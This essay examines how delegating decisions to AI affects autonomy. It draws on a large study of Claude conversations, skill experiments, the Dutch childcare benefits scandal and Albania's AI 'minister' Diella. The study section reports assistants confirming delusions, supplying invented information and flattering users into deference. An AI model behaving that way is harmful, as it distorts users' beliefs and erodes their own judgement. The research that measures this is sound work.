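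Krook defends the premise by arguing that people without freedom cannot be truly happy. He doesn't need this doubtful claim, because the slave of Pettit's kindly master is unfree however he feels. The step from better machines to more delegation needs more support. Krook imagines a self-driving car, built to prevent harm, that won't take its owner to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. Whether the party is worth the risk depends on how much the friendship matters to her, which neither skill at driving nor an excellent forecast of the risk can settle. A system could learn her priorities from her past choices, but it might then fail to detect when she changes her mind.

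### Skill, authorship and the wish to decide

Krook compares life under a very capable AI to a conservatorship, in which a judge gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone who supposedly cannot manage them. From 2008 to 2021, the singer Britney Spears lived under one that let her father control her money, her work and whether she could marry.

The comparison is useful, but it fits only part of his argument. Spears kept her skills, since she toured and choreographed dances during those years. She also still wanted to decide for herself, and told the court in 2021 that she wanted her life back. She lost authorship, because somebody else was making the decisions.

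Evidence that people are losing a skill, the wish to decide, or authorship of their decisions is weak evidence that they are losing the other two. A sailor who relies on satellite navigation may lose the skill of steering by the stars but still choose every port. A person can also lose the wish to decide while keeping both skill and authorship. Krook reports that many users of dating apps are tired of choosing between profiles, and that Tinder has tested a system that selects matches for them. A man who welcomes this is still able and free to choose for himself, but would rather not.

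### Decisions handed over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of how people hand decisions to an AI assistant, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors listed Anthropic as their affiliation. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped Kulveit write the paper on gradual disempowerment.

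Under one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could lead her to believe, falsely, that the forest is poor scrubland. It could pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife, against her own values. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she sends because she is short of time.

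The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what somebody values, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. In a severe case of potentially distorted belief, the assistant confirms a delusion or supplies invented information. In a severe case involving values, the user systematically hands over moral judgement, and in one involving actions, the user hands over many decisions in several areas of life.

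An AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of Opus's grades fell within one level of the human grade.

Severe cases were rare. Opus rated 0.076 per cent of conversations, about one in 1,300, as having severe potential for distorted belief, and a smaller share as having severe potential for distorted values or actions. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted belief. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on health, but in under 1 per cent of those on software, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Such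 potential was also more common among users who showed signs of distress, emotional attachment to the assistant or deference to its authority.

In some conversations, users asked what to write to a romantic interest, appeared to send the answer word for word, and came back for the next message. A few later wrote that they regretted it and that "it wasn't me". Someone who does this has let the assistant write for them, and on Frankfurt's account it is hard to call the message their own. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had acted against their values, and in 0.048 per cent they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs. They treat both figures as lower bounds, since people who regret a message seldom return to tell the chatbot.

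Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. Those in which users had come to believe something false also did, presumably because the users didn't know it was false. Approval was well below average when the conversation showed that users had acted or judged against their own values, often with signs of regret. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect harm, because they fall mainly when the user has already noticed it.

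Companies use such preferences to train assistants, which could make the problem worse. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. Choosing answers by its scores did not much change the rate of disempowering answers. That is mildly reassuring about this model, but it also means that ordinary training may do little to correct the problem. The share of rated conversations with the potential to disempower users rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or different people had started leaving ratings.

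The rates are uncertain, and the researchers warn against reading them as precise. A Claude model graded Claude's conversations, and it may miss habits it shares with the model it grades. Agreement within one level is also a loose standard on a four-level scale. Because the events are so rare, small errors matter a great deal. If Opus had wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 1,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would have exceeded the 0.076 per cent it reported.

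A rate per conversation is also a poor guide to the risk per person. If someone held 300 conversations a year, each with the average risk, their chance of at least one with severe potential for distorted belief would be about 20 per cent. But the cases probably cluster among a much smaller group who meet the problem repeatedly. The study could not follow people between conversations, so it could not detect dependence that builds up over hundreds of individually mild requests.

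### Skills that people fail to learn or may lose

Experiments on skill can directly compare people with and without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python code library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Both researchers had ties to Anthropic, where Shen did the work as part of a fellowship programme.

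The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the group without it, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and at every level of experience those without AI scored higher than those with it.

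The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people would need to check an AI system's code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what had gone wrong, while the typical programmer with AI ran into only one.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. The group without AI took 23 minutes on average.

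| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
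| Kept asking the assistant to check or fix the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are very small, and the participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able. The comparison between people with and without AI is sounder because they were randomly assigned, but it covers only about an hour's work, for a flat fee, on a library that nobody needed for a job. It measures how much people learned, so it doesn't show whether using AI erodes skills they already have. It also doesn't show whether people accept wrong answers, since the assistant could solve both tasks correctly.

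*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested participants on logic puzzles without AI, then let them request simulated AI help, then tested them again without it. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final test than those who didn't. However, participants chose whether to ask, so part of the difference may reflect existing differences between the two groups.

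*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to the teams of two elite competitions. The paper's explanation is that competitions held without AI select people who use it to practise more effectively and screen out those who use it instead of practising. The evidence is observational, but it fits the Trio experiment.

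*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a broader review of the problem, notes that controlled studies repeatedly find that people perform better with AI but that their ability afterwards is unchanged or reduced. It cautions that these studies do not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Researchers can measure learning in small experiments, and companies can measure use across millions of people, but almost nobody measures learning in groups that large.

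Medicine is a better place to look for the loss of an existing skill, because experienced doctors already have skills they could lose. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial with 795 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1 per cent of patients when using the software, compared with 46.6 per cent without it. Experts, who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, improved clearly, while less experienced doctors showed no significant gain.

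That trial measured performance with the software running. Findings conflict on what happens when doctors go back to working without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* cites an article that found a deskilling effect after the introduction of such software, but describes the evidence as scarce. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. Their retrospective study covered only six doctors, however, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the result. Comparing a hospital before and after it buys the software can also mislead, because its patients or workload may have changed in the meantime.

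### How far this supports Krook

People do hand work over to AI when it is easy, as Krook expects. In early trials of Shen and Tamkin's Trio experiment, about a third of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. But these were paid crowd workers who had good reason to finish quickly. In the main experiment, only 16 of the 25 AI users whose recordings survived asked for any code, and only four asked for code alone. Some people delegate everything as soon as they can and others don't, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people in general become dependent on AI.

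Krook's claim about deskilling is well supported for people learning something new, but much less so for people who already know it. Even the stronger evidence covers only particular tasks. A programmer who never learned to find errors in Trio can still decide whether to change jobs or whom to vote for. To link AI use to critical thinking in general, Krook cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. But people may well trust AI most on tasks that need little thought, and the survey asked workers about their thinking without testing it.

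Losing a skill does threaten authorship when the person needs that skill to check the result. If the programmer must approve code she can't read, she is in the same position as the official who signs a refusal without knowing the reasons.

None of these studies tests whether institutions will start to resist human decisions, or whether people could recover what they had lost. A participant who failed the Trio quiz could have read the manual the next day, but a hospital that had stopped training radiologists would find it much harder to recover.

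The wish to make one's own decisions matters most, because people who still have it can relearn a skill or demand a decision back. It is also the hardest of the three to study. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked the assistant whether to shower or eat first, and others who asked it to think for them. Many were in acute distress, and giving someone in that state an answer may be kind. The high ratings for such conversations might come from flattery or, as the researchers acknowledge, from a lasting human desire to defer. Only a study that followed the same people for years could show whether the wish to decide returns after the crisis.

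### Help that widens what a person can choose

The opposing view is that people have never governed themselves alone. They rely on spectacles, maps, lawyers and friends, and most would have less control over their lives without them. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a radical version of this view in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook and uses it to look up a museum's address. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. If they are right, taking the notebook away would reduce his autonomy, and it makes little sense to complain that he depends on it.

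Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, treat dependence as a normal part of human life, as relational accounts of autonomy do. They point to isolated users whom companion chatbots helped, including students who said the chatbots had eased their suicidal thoughts. Removing warm language from every chatbot would take that help away. They also warn that the same sympathetic sentence can console one person and trap another, so the danger depends on how a relationship develops over time.

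Help of this kind can give people new choices. For example, a tenant may not know that her landlord must return her deposit. If an assistant explains the rule and drafts a letter, she can choose whether to claim the money. She has learned little law and written almost nothing, but the decision is more her own than it was before. Sharma and colleagues accept this when they say that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values.

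This is a convincing answer to anyone who treats all reliance as a loss, but it doesn't remove the worry about authorship. Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself and had accepted each one before he relied on it. An assistant produces new judgements, including judgements about what its user ought to want, and the company behind it can change how it does so overnight. If the tenant asks whether she *should* confront her landlord and simply does what the answer recommends, she is using the assistant much more like an adviser than a memory, and she is unlikely to get a reliable answer if she asks it about the company's interests.

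Good human advisers ask what their client wants before they recommend anything. An assistant can do the same, and in the grading scheme that Sharma and colleagues used, a conversation that helps users clarify their own values counts as harmless. But users often ask for a verdict and give higher ratings to an assistant that provides one. A company that wants to protect users' judgement may have to accept lower ratings for some conversations, at least in the short term.

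## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and human review of automated decisions

In the 2010s, the Dutch tax office ran parents' applications for childcare benefits through software that looked for signs of error, and parents were not free to ignore the result. An official reviewed each application the software picked out, but the tax office still wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The whole cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Many governments rely on the same safeguard, known as a human in the loop, in which a person must approve a system's output before it takes effect. The Dutch case shows how that safeguard can fail, but officials, legislators and judges also did much of the harm without using software.

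### How the software scored applications

The benefit covers part of what parents spend on registered childcare, from a third for families with high incomes to 96 per cent for some with low ones. The tax office pays it in advance, based on parents' own estimates of their income, and settles the difference later. This gets money to families quickly but leaves the scheme open to abuse. From 2011 the office focused increasingly on fraud, especially after a criminal gang registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

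In 2013 the office introduced what it called a risk-classification model. The most detailed account of it is *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. This produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. Each month the model scored all applications between 0 and 1, with higher scores for those that looked more like the incorrect examples. Staff then checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. The office also described the rule as checking every application above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that.

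One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. On the scorecard for May 2018, it was worth 8 points or minus 1. The director of the benefits office said that not being Dutch raised the risk score, but never enough to make it high by itself. The software counted people with two passports as Dutch if one was Dutch, and it did not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

Foreigners who live in the Netherlands lawfully can claim the benefit, so the office had a legitimate reason to check their right to live there, but none of its indicators covered this. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the office's use of nationality was unlawful because it could have used less intrusive information, and that the office had discriminated against applicants. The office removed the nationality indicator in October 2018 only because it no longer helped to predict errors.

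The tax administration confirmed in writing that officials reviewing a case did not know why the system had selected it. They could not see which indicators had produced the score, and knew only that something about the file was supposed to be suspicious. Had an official known the reason, she could have checked a map if it was an implausible journey to the nursery, or discounted it if it was largely a foreign passport. Without knowing the reason, she might well have kept looking after finding nothing wrong.

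### From a flag to a debt

A high score was not a finding of fraud, but it could lead the office to delay its decision and the payment, and the office usually wrote to the parents for documents. Parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer, according to *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International's report on the algorithm's role in the scandal. An official who found even a small error could label the parent a fraudster. If a childcare contract lacked a signature, or parents had paid their own share of the costs late, the office could stop the benefit and reclaim everything it had already paid.

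A hypothetical example shows how severe this was. A family's childcare costs €15,000 a year and the benefit covers 90 per cent, so the office pays €13,500. The parents owe the remaining €1,500 but pay only €1,000. Under a proportional rule, the office would recalculate the benefit on the €14,500 they can show they spent, and they would repay €450. Under the all-or-nothing approach, they would have had to repay the full €13,500. A richer family with the same bill and shortfall, but a benefit covering a third of the costs, would have had to repay €5,000. Poorer parents often ended up with larger debts because they had received more help.

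The office also refused to let parents repay in instalments if it classed them as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Amnesty International found that the office automatically put people it had labelled as fraudsters in this category if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000. The family in the example would have met both conditions, and nobody would have had to ask what they had intended. Officials had a reason to be strict, because the office had to show that its new methods of detecting fraud recovered enough money to cover their cost. Some parents lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke up under the strain.

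By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received compensation of at least €30,000. Amnesty International warned that others would wait for years. In January 2025, a committee was still advising the government on how to speed up the payments.

### Harm that needed no algorithm

The rule that ruined families predated the software. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, recommended a hardship clause that would let the tax office depart from the rules in distressing cases. According to the parliamentary inquiry's report, Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the cabinet refused, essentially arguing that an office with so many payments to make had to work like a machine, and that exceptions would be sand in its gears. Parliament passed the law without the clause.

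The law was harsh, but it did not clearly require all-or-nothing recovery. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry, blamed legislators for leaving a key provision, Article 26, open to interpretation. The tax office chose the severe reading, and the administrative courts upheld it for years. The highest of these courts is part of the Council of State, which had originally asked for a hardship clause. The court abandoned the all-or-nothing approach only in October 2019. The 2020 inquiry found that legislators, the tax office and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law.

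Officials also found suspects without the scoring software. A team set up in 2013 looked for people who organised fraud, often at childcare agencies, and the office treated the agencies' customers as a group. One such case led to the National Ombudsman's critical report of 2017, which concerned 232 families. In another, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Officials acted on prejudice and used a database search to find the applicants, which clerks could have done more slowly with paper files.

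A rough calculation also suggests that the software selected only a minority of the victims. If staff reviewed 100 applications a month from the start of 2013 to the end of 2019, they reviewed 8,400, far fewer than the 42,000 parents who had come forward by June 2021. The gap is large even though the true number of reviews may be higher, since the office also spoke of checking every application scoring above 0.8, and some of the 42,000 may not have been victims.

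The software made suspicion of foreigners routine and hid the reasons for it from the people who were supposed to check its work. Under a proportional rule, a family it flagged would probably have faced a late payment and an annoying letter. That could still hurt a family with little money, but they would seldom have lost their home. Even a family the software had never flagged could lose everything under the all-or-nothing rule if an official found a small error some other way. The 2020 inquiry barely covered the software because risk profiles that used nationality were outside its remit, so the omission isn't evidence that the profiles were harmless.

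van Dam (2020), in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, his speech as chair of that inquiry, said that ministers and senior officials had had several opportunities to prevent or repair the damage. They treated the system as something that simply had to run as it did, which is close to what Castoriadis meant by heteronomy. Lawyers, journalists, whistle-blowers and members of parliament eventually made them change it, so the Dutch had not lost their collective autonomy. But the correction took years, partly because the tax administration gave out wrong information. In July 2017 it told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, and the director of its benefits office withdrew that statement only in April 2019.

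Data-driven fraud profiling continued after the scandal. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to it because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

### Do reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

The Dutch reviewers had very little information, so their failure doesn't prove that better-informed people would also fail. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own information should raise doubt. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from the evidence that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes agencies more willing to adopt faulty tools, and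 lets them blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

The experimental evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people follow a prediction more readily when it comes from an algorithm than when the same prediction comes from a human expert. They found no such effect in any of the three, including one with 1,345 civil servants.

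In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group it concerned, whether the advice came from software or from an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It could lead a reviewer to accept a flag on someone with a foreign name but question one on someone with a Dutch name. But they did not find it among the civil servants, who took part shortly after the benefits scandal. They suspect that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

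These results show that people trust an algorithm no more than an expert, but they may still trust both too much. A reviewer who accepts a wrong score for the same reasons she would accept a colleague's wrong opinion still lets the mistake through.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether risk scores affected a court's decisions in real cases about releasing people after an arrest. Chance determined whether the judge saw an assessment that scored the person's risk of missing a court date or committing a new crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that seeing the scores made little difference to decisions overall. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed the trial, found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the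 accuracy of decisions on cash bail, and that letting the algorithm decide alone would have made them worse.

This trial is good evidence that experienced decision-makers don't always rubber-stamp a score. But judges expect to give reasons, they hear from defence lawyers, and the factors behind this score are public. Few benefits officials work in these conditions. The judges' decisions also didn't improve, so the trial doesn't support the hope that people and software will correct each other's errors.

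For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), published by the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests before fairness. They were private-sector employees in an experiment, but the Dutch officials also worked for an organisation with a strong interest in the result.

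*Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) distinguishes passive overreliance on a system, when people are overconfident in it or tired of checking it, from forced overreliance, when circumstances compel them to depend on it. Training and more time might reduce the passive kind, but they would have done little for a Dutch official who could not see the reasons for a score, whose office wanted money back, and who had no hardship clause to apply when she felt sorry for a family. The same distinction matters for officers who review targets proposed by AI.

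Human review can therefore protect people when the reviewer knows the grounds for a recommendation and can actually reject it without being penalized. Even then, it protects claimants only from mistakes in applying the existing rules. If a rule is unjust, an attentive reviewer will apply it more accurately. Green's proposal deals with this better than individual review. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned oversight works, before elected representatives or the public decide whether to allow the algorithm.

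### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Organisations may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law allows it and contains suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

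Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can add an official to the end of the process and argue that the article no longer applies. In 2019 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens set out to examine, among other things, whether the Dutch tax office had breached Article 22, but the breaches it found concerned the unnecessary and discriminatory use of nationality. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million, as the trade publication Computable reported.

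The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023. A German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could say it had decided nothing, the lender could say a person had decided, and the applicant could not hold either of them to Article 22. Drivers for Uber and Ola have used the same article against the companies in Dutch courts.

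The judgment would probably apply to some of the benefits office's steps and not others. A high score could delay a family's money before any official had formed a view, and it is hard to see what human judgement went into that delay. An official, at least formally, made the later decision to call a parent a fraudster. A court would have to ask how strongly the official had relied on the score, and an office that keeps no record of how often its staff disagree with the software would struggle to answer.

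In February 2025 the Court of Justice also strengthened the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court said she was entitled to learn, in understandable terms, which procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data. It also said a company that claims this information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The ruling would have given a stronger case to Dutch parents who asked what they had done wrong and got no answer.

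Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so a successor to the Dutch model would probably qualify. An interface that hid the reasons for a score would be hard to defend under Article 14.

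Authorities do not have to meet this standard yet. The duties for systems of this kind were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives agencies time to test whether their reviewers can find errors, which Article 14 largely assumes. They could mix files with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many the reviewers catch.

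### Can anyone still be responsible?

All these rules assume that somebody can answer for a decision. In the preprint *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to prove that this becomes impossible once people and sufficiently autonomous AI systems continually adapt to each other. They set four conditions for a fair division of responsibility: nobody is responsible for an outcome they did not help to cause, nobody's share exceeds their ability to foresee the outcome, at least one share is big enough to matter, and all the shares add up to 1.

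The proof concerns loops in which AI systems and people influence each other. Tibebu and Shemtaga rate each system's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They argue that if the lowest rating in the loop is *a*, no member can foresee the loop's joint outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. In a loop of *n* members, their shares of responsibility can then add up to at most *n* × (1 − *a*). When this is less than 1, some responsibility belongs to nobody. In their example of automated trading, a loop of three members with a rating of 0.7 gives 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Audits cannot remove this gap unless the systems also become less autonomous.

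The result does not apply where people only review a system's output and the system does not react to them in the same round of decisions. On this view the Dutch arrangement posed no special problem, since the software scored an application and an official then reviewed it. But officials may still have influenced the software over time, because the office kept training it on new examples of correct and incorrect applications. If those examples included the officials' own verdicts, their suspicions would have shaped later scores. The preprint's model does not capture such gradual influence well because it treats the connections between people and systems as fixed.

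The weakest part of the argument is the limit on foresight. Suppose a man speeds through a village, knowing that he has a one in a hundred chance of killing somebody, and he kills a pedestrian. The preprint measures foresight as the probability of an outcome given what a person did and knew, so his share of responsibility could be no more than 1 per cent. Most of the responsibility for the death would belong to nobody, even though no AI was involved. Yet most people would hold him fully responsible because he chose to take the risk. A minister who deploys a system knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour makes a similar choice.

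Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible as a whole. Courts already do something like this when they hold each of several defendants liable for all of a shared harm. The preprint's tests checked that the mathematics behaved as predicted on 3,000 artificial networks, so they don't show how real institutions assign blame. Its practical advice is still sensible: an agency that wants clear responsibility should not let software adapt to its reviewers while they are reviewing it.

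Even without autonomous machines, responsibility in the benefits scandal was spread thinly. One ministry made the policy, another carried it out, and the courts approved it, so each could blame the others. The whole cabinet resigned, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next one. The Tweede Kamer inquiry found that for too long nobody at the top had both seen how serious the problems were and taken responsibility for the whole. A government could give one minister that duty and the power to suspend the system, whether software or clerks do the scoring.

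## Albania's AI minister and the authority of better decisions

In September 2025, Albania made Prime Minister Edi Rama legally responsible for an AI system called Diella. Few people abroad noticed, because Rama had announced that Diella itself would be a minister. He said it would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts, and rid them entirely of corruption. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, the government gave no details of how people would oversee the system or stop others from manipulating it.

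Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, but corruption in public contracts has long hindered its bid. Rama told the New York Times in January 2026 that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and isn't afraid of reprisals, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). He called Albania a country of cousins, where fair dealing is hard. A system like the one he described might well award contracts better than officials do, though there is no public evidence that Diella has awarded any. Philosophers disagree about whether better decisions would give such a system any authority over people.

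### A minister without a seat in the cabinet

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft. According to the government's own figures, reported in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, Diella had handled 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and digitally stamped 36,000 documents, but stamping certificates for people who are entitled to them is very different from choosing between bidders.

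On 12 September 2025, President Bajram Begaj issued a decree that appointed Rama and made him responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. When journalists asked Begaj whether this broke the constitution, he avoided calling Diella's role a ministerial post, Newsday (2025) reported. Three days later he approved a cabinet of 16 members that did not include Diella. Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

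On 18 September, the government showed parliament a three-minute speech by Diella's avatar on two large screens. Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, complained to DW that the opposition had debated an avatar instead of the government's programme.

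Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the clauses on Diella, arguing that the president had no power to create a new kind of ministry. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. It held that it could not review the clauses in the abstract because they addressed one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rules. It also held that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over powers that were not their own, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). Two judges dissented.

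The court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën* (2026), it said that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility always stays with the body or official who holds that power by law. Rama's clause therefore remains in force, but ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the judges did not confirm that it is constitutional.

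### Who awards the contracts

In October 2025, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions, and an IT specialist it interviewed called the system "just a chatbot". IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. On 25 September, Rama presented Diella at the UN General Assembly as a way to make the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

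People still award the contracts, and other people can reverse them. In May 2026, the state's central purchasing body chose two companies to install electronic passport gates at the ports of Durrës and Sarandë, for 37 per cent less than the budget allowed. A losing bidder complained, and the Public Procurement Commission gave it the contract instead. Faktor.al's *SPAK zbarkon në KPP* (2026), which relies partly on unnamed sources, says that the commission never published this decision and that anti-corruption prosecutors are looking into it.

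The same prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, where they accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, IntelliNews reports. They have charged the agency's director, her deputy and two company owners, but by August 2026 they had not indicted anyone, and the accusations remain unproven. The suspect tenders do not include Diella's development.

Tirana Times reports that prosecutors also say suspects used threats and violence to make rival companies withdraw their complaints. If that is true, software that cannot take a bribe would have solved only part of the problem, since a frightened company may never submit a bid. People also have to write the specifications, enter the bids and maintain the servers, and they could favour their friends and relatives.

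### Ninety-five right awards against eighty

Suppose Albania finishes the system and it picks the right bid for 95 of every 100 contracts, while an experienced official picks the right one for 80. These numbers are invented. At those rates, the official would make 200 mistakes over 1,000 contracts and the system would make 50.

Joseph Raz's theory of authority, the service conception, gives a clear reason to follow the system. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that authority exists to serve the people under it. According to his normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that a person is subject to an authority is to show that she will act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by deciding for herself. The official already has reasons to choose the best bid, because the law and the taxpayers' interests require it, and she will choose it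 more often if she follows the system.

Raz adds that a directive should replace a person's own assessment of the reasons it covers, rather than be weighed alongside it. Suppose each contract has two bidders and the official's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. The two will disagree on 23 awards in every 100, and the system will be right in 19 of those. If the official follows her own view whenever they disagree, she will get 80 awards right, the same as without the system. She should overrule it only when she has a special reason to think it is wrong, such as knowing that the winning company's address is a demolished building. If she does this four times and is right three times, the total rises from 95 to 97.

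The percentage of contracts awarded correctly also does not show how much money went to the wrong companies. Suppose there are 100 contracts, of which 95 are worth €100,000 each and five are worth €10 million each. A system that gets only the five large ones wrong scores 95 per cent but sends 84 per cent of the money to the wrong companies. An official who gets 20 small ones wrong scores 80 per cent but misdirects only about 3 per cent of the money. Anyone who wanted to steal through such a system would target the large contracts, and its published accuracy would still be high.

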